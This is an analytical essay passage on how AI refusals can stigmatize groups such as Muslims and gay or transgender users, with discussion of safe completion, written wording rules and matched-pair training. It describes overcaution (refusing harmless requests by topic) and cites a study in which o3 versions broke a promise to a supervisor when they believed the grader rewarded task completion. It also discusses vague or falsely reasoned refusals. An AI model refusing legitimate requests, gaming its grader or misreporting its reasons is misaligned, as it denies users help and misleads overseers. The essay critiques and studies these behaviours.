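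Judging requests by topic can be misleading even if the estimate of harm is accurate. Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 requests about Muslims and 1,000 about Buddhists, and people who want abusive material send 10% of the requests about Muslims and 2% of those about Buddhists. A filter that uses only the topic, and refuses if the chance of misuse is above 5%, would block every request about Muslims, including 900 harmless ones, and none about Buddhists.

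The filter is behaving correctly by the standards of harm-only training. A 5% limit makes sense if one misuse does as much harm as 19 harmless answers do good. Answering all the requests about Muslims would then do 900 units of good and 1,900 of harm, while answering all those about Buddhists would do 980 units of good and 380 of harm. Since the filter can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones within a topic, it gets the best possible total by refusing the requests about Muslims and answering those about Buddhists.

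The message these refusals send to users is much worse than the arithmetic behind them. Someone who asks when Ramadan starts is refused, while someone who asks about a Buddhist festival gets an answer, so both could conclude that Islam is a dangerous subject. Muslims lose the most help because they probably ask many of the harmless questions about Islam. People who hate Muslims caused this by sending abusive requests, and more such people would strengthen the case for refusing.

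### What better detection would fix

A defender of harm-only training can answer that the filter is too crude. A system that read each request could separate questions about Ramadan from requests for abuse. It might, for example, catch 95% of misuse and wrongly flag 2% of harmless requests, whatever the topic.

| | About Muslims | About Buddhists |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 900 | 980 |
| Refused by the topic filter | 900 | 0 |
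| Refused by the better detector | 18 | 20 |
| Requests for abuse | 100 | 20 |
| Blocked by the topic filter | 100 | 0 |
| Blocked by the better detector | 95 | 19 |

The better detector turns away 38 harmless people instead of 900, divides them almost evenly between the topics, and blocks more of the abuse. This is a strong reply, and it suggests that a developer whose assistant refuses questions about gay actors' public marriages should improve the assistant's estimates of harm before worrying about phrasing.

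But a good detector may still use the topic as evidence. Suppose a certain ambiguous phrase is twice as common in requests for abuse as in harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, a request that contains it has an 18% chance of being misuse if it is about Muslims, and about a 4% chance if it is about Buddhists. If the assistant refuses requests with more than a 5% chance of misuse, it refuses the first and answers the second, even though they differ only in the religion they name. Far fewer people will get these refusals, but anyone who compares the two replies will still see the same contrast.

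Better detection also doesn't improve the wording of correct refusals. If there is no evidence that an actor is gay, even an assistant with a perfect detector would decline to guess. It would still have to choose between a respectful refusal and one that treats being gay as an accusation.

### Counting stigma as a harm

The strongest reply is that stigma is itself a harm. If an insulting refusal makes gay users feel ashamed or leads other people to think less of them, a complete account of harm should include this. The developer could add a term to the formula:

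score = usefulness × safety − w × stigma

Here w is the weight the developer gives to stigma. A small weight can break a tie. Say the neutral refusal in Case A has a stigma of 0 and the "allegation" reply has a stigma of 0.5. With w at 0.1, the neutral reply still scores 0.2 but the insulting one falls to 0.15. If β is 0.02, training then reduces the share of insulting refusals to about 3%, compared with 30% when the two replies tied.

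This shows that training can discourage stigmatizing refusals, but the developer's score then depends on what a reply implies about people, which harm-only training leaves out. Adler could welcome the change, but Anderson and Pildes would object to putting expressive and material harms on a single scale.

Even a developer who sides with Adler has to quantify stigma. That would take reader experiments, followed by a grader that can predict how readers would respond to new wordings. The grader would also need to compare two or more replies, because a score for a single reply can't capture the contrast in Case B. The developer would have to decide whose reactions count, and how much useful help it is prepared to give up to avoid a given amount of stigma. The second decision is easy when two replies are equally useful, but not when the only way to treat two groups alike is to help one of them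 less.

### Safe completion

Some developers have tried to reduce outright refusals instead. Under OpenAI's method, safe completion, a model gives as much help as is safe and withholds only the dangerous part. Yuan and colleagues explain that OpenAI's earlier training taught models to decide whether a request was malicious, then either comply fully or refuse. Slight changes in wording could change the decision. OpenAI's o3 gave full calculations when asked a technical question about igniting a firework compound from a distance, but refused when asked for the same information more bluntly.

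Under that kind of training, a refusal is in effect a judgment of the user's intentions. Safe completion depends instead on whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier, so the assistant can withhold a detail from everyone without deciding that this user is a criminal. When asked the technical version of the fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the numbers, then suggested safety standards to consult and offered to draft a checklist for the equipment supplier, in case the user was planning a professional display. If a user openly says they intend to hurt someone, OpenAI still wants the model to refuse.

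In training, the model first learns from examples of direct answers, safe completions, and polite refusals that give a brief reason and an alternative. It then practises on further requests, using the score that multiplies usefulness by safety. To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5. This comparison is more realistic but less controlled, because those models differ in many other ways.

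They tested both pairs on about 9,000 real ChatGPT requests on topics such as crime, hate speech and private information, with AI models grading the replies. In the controlled comparison, safe completion made replies safer when the user's purpose was unclear. Otherwise, safety was about the same, except for a small drop on malicious requests about crime. Safe replies to malicious requests became more helpful by over 1 point on the four-point scale, mainly because the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of flat refusals.

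People also judged pairs of replies to 2,000 of the requests, all about illegal behaviour. Three to five reviewers looked at each pair without knowing which model wrote which reply.

| Comparison | Training | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

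The reviewers called the remaining pairs ties. When they considered helpfulness and safety together, they again tended to prefer safe completion. This is good evidence that a model can refuse less without becoming more dangerous. It also fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that people minded refusals containing general information the least.

Reviewers in these tests were not asked what a reply suggested about the user or a group. Safe completion should still reduce stigmatizing signals indirectly, because someone who gets most of what they asked for has less reason to look for a hidden judgment. But a partial answer can still stigmatize. If the assistant in Case C had added two sentences about comfortable shoes, it would still have treated the runner as too fragile for a training plan. Li and colleagues found that newer OpenAI models expressed disapproval more often as their apologies disappeared,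 although nobody has shown that safe completion caused this.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a different method, which steers the reply towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing the decision to refuse. It treats the decision and the wording as separate problems, as Case A requires. But an explanation is only an improvement if it doesn't insult people.

### Written rules about wording

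Developers can also tell a model, or the people and models that grade it, which wordings to avoid. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules does this with contrasting examples. If a user asks for a graphic sex scene, the assistant may reply "Sorry, I can't write explicit sexual content" and offer a milder version. OpenAI rejects "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" because it could sound judgmental. Both replies withhold the same scene, so training against harm alone would give no reason to prefer either on that basis. OpenAI's rule does, though the approved reply is also more useful because it offers a milder version.

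Other examples deal with unfounded suspicion. If someone types "legal insider trading", OpenAI wants the assistant to explain how company insiders can legally trade shares, without announcing that insider trading is unethical. If someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb and says nothing about building one, the assistant should calculate it without asking whether they plan to build the bomb, because OpenAI doesn't want it to question users about their intentions to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI also wants the assistant to respond warmly whether a user is proud to be Black, Asian or white. Llama 3 8B failed a similar test when it refused to respond to someone who was proud of being Jewish.

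Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives a reason for such rules. Claude should imagine 1,000 people sending the same message, such as a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Most are probably curious or want to stay safe. Anthropic writes that assuming they meant harm "would insult the people asking for legitimate reasons", while a basic safety answer would give the few malicious ones little extra help. If Claude must decline a request that is almost always innocent, it can do so without judgment and acknowledge that this user probably means no harm.

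This exercise guards against insulting individual users, but it protects groups less well. Claude could imagine 1,000 people asking about Islam, then 1,000 asking about Buddhism, and still reach the same policies as the topic filter. Anthropic lists equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups among the values Claude should weigh. Claude could protect groups more directly by imagining the same message with a different group in it.

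OpenAI has a similar rule, which requires the assistant to apply the same standards in similar situations. In its example, two students, Mike and Maria, submit identical proofs of the Pythagorean theorem. If Mike's proof gets a 5, Maria's can't get a 4.5. The example is about marking, but a developer could apply the same idea to refusals. This fairness rule has OpenAI's highest level of authority, so users and operators can't override it. OpenAI's main advice on how to word refusals has the lowest level, so even hints in the conversation can override it. However, a top-level rule about illegal behaviour also tells the assistant not to shame users for asking.

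### Whether models follow these rules

The best evidence that rules can change a model's wording comes from *SpecEval*, an audit in which GPT models did well on OpenAI's old rule that refusals should be brief and not preachy. The audit tested each of 46 OpenAI rules with 20 requests, so the result for any single rule is fairly rough. But Anthropic's models did worse on this rule even though they followed OpenAI's rules better overall, so OpenAI had plausibly trained its models on that style.

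A model can follow a rule about style and still stigmatize people. The refusal "Sorry, I can't discuss homosexuality" would probably satisfy the old rule because it is short, apologetic and not preachy, but it would still suggest that being gay is unmentionable.

AI graders can also follow the wording of a rule at the expense of its purpose. OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm required models to offer only generic advice and admit they lacked training. In one test, *SpecEval*'s AI judges marked replies as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, though CPR could save someone's life. A grader with a rule against stigmatizing language might penalize a reply to a historian's question about stigma, or approve a contemptuous reply that avoided the words listed in the rule.

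OpenAI warns that a model can learn to give the right replies in training for reasons nobody intended, and then behave badly in new situations. For example, an assistant might learn not to call gay people's lives "sensitive" without learning to treat their questions like anyone else's. In March 2026, OpenAI published tests intended to cover as many of its rules as possible with few examples. It reports broad improvement over successive models, though part of that improvement comes from judging old models by newer rules. Such tests can reveal large failures, but they can miss a difference in how a model treats two groups if they include a request about only one.

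### Training on matched pairs

A developer could score the comparison directly by giving the model two requests that differ only in the group they name and lowering its score if it treats them differently. For the runner in Case C, the pair could be her request and the same request from someone who mentions being left-handed. The assistant would score highest by writing a plan for each person.

The penalty for unequal treatment has to be the right size, and sometimes there shouldn't be one. Suppose a joke about Germans scores 0.6, the available joke about Nigerians scores 0.1 because it draws on a racist stereotype, and refusing either scores 0.4. Without a penalty, the best policy is to tell the German joke and refuse the Nigerian one, for a total of 1.0. Refusing both scores 0.8 and telling both scores 0.7. A penalty of 0.3 lowers that 1.0 to 0.7, which is less than the score for refusing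 both, so the model will learn to refuse both jokes. Users then lose a harmless joke about Germans, with no benefit to Nigerians.

A smaller penalty of 0.1 would leave the unequal policy in first place. It would be better for the model to write a joke about Nigerians that is as mild as the one about Germans, and it might find one if graders rewarded good jokes about both. Matched pairs are therefore most useful for requests like the runner's, where the group should make no difference. For jokes, someone still has to judge whether the difference is justified.

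Neither Yuan and colleagues nor *SpecEval* tested this remedy on refusals. The argument for it rests on arithmetic, and a model trained on a few hundred pairs may not also be fair to groups missing from them.

### What else a model may learn

Training a model to refuse certain requests may affect its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic believes that even narrow training often has broad effects on a model's understanding of who it is. For example, it worries that if Claude were taught always to recommend professional help when a user raised an emotional subject, even when this wasn't in the user's interest, Claude would come to see itself as something that cares more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to. This trait could then show up in unrelated conversations.

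The constitution presents this as Anthropic's current understanding and gives no experiment to support it. If it is right, the harm from the reply in Case C goes beyond one missing training plan. Rewarding the model for sending transgender users to healthcare providers might teach it that it is the kind of assistant that avoids responsibility for them. It might equally teach a milder lesson, such as a habit of recommending doctors.

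A model can also learn what its grader likes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of o3 saved at different points in its training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing a task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

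The copies of an early version broke the promise 40% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they had learned that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded, even when this conflicted with what it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted.

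The experiment gives developers who score stigma a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that any released assistant is polite only to please a grader. It didn't involve refusals, and these versions of o3 came from a training run without safety training. Still, a model could learn which refusals the grader scores as respectful, and then treat people differently in conversations it predicts won't be graded. Højmark and colleagues point out that training such a model out of bad behaviour may only make it better at predicting what graders reward. Developers should therefore check the results with readers whose answers weren't used in training.

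### The costs of avoiding offence

A grader that penalizes only insulting implications would encourage the assistant to give false reasons for refusing. In Case A, for example, the assistant could learn to say "I don't know" even about an actor who has discussed his husband on television. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to tell even white lies, and its ban on deception covers "misleading implicature" as well as false statements.

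OpenAI gives an example of an honest reason for refusing that would suit Case A. A user demands a yes or no answer to whether a private person's phone number starts with a 5, and the assistant declines because either answer could disclose private information. If asked whether an actor is gay, the assistant could likewise say that it doesn't answer such questions either way, because if it answered only when the person was straight, a refusal would reveal that the person wasn't. This treats gay and straight actors alike and is a good reason, provided that the assistant really follows the rule.

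An assistant can also avoid a penalty by being vague. If it changes the subject or quietly does half of the job, it says nothing that a grader can object to. Anthropic counts deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty and calls them "epistemic cowardice". It also objects to giving someone a watered-down version of a task without telling them. A plain refusal would serve the runner in Case C better than a friendly reply that leaves her to discover there is no plan, because she could immediately ask why or look elsewhere.

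An assistant that tries too hard not to sound judgmental may be too soft on people who deserve criticism. OpenAI handles this well in its example about racist jokes. In the approved reply, the assistant says it doesn't write content that insults people based on race or ethnicity. This tells the user what is wrong with the jokes without the lecture about treating everyone with kindness, which OpenAI rejects as preachy.

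OpenAI's example about bullying is less convincing. A user says that he likes to taunt a boy at school for being gay and has run out of ideas. In the approved reply, the assistant declines to write taunts about someone's identity and offers to think up playful ways to get laughs without putting anyone down. The reply is polite, withholds everything harmful and doesn't shame the user, so it would do well on most of the scores discussed here. But it never mentions the boy. If he saw it, he might reasonably wonder whether the assistant minded what was happening to him or only objected to the wording. Adding a sentence such as "He doesn't deserve that, and it can do him real damage" would make the reply firmer without insulting anybody.
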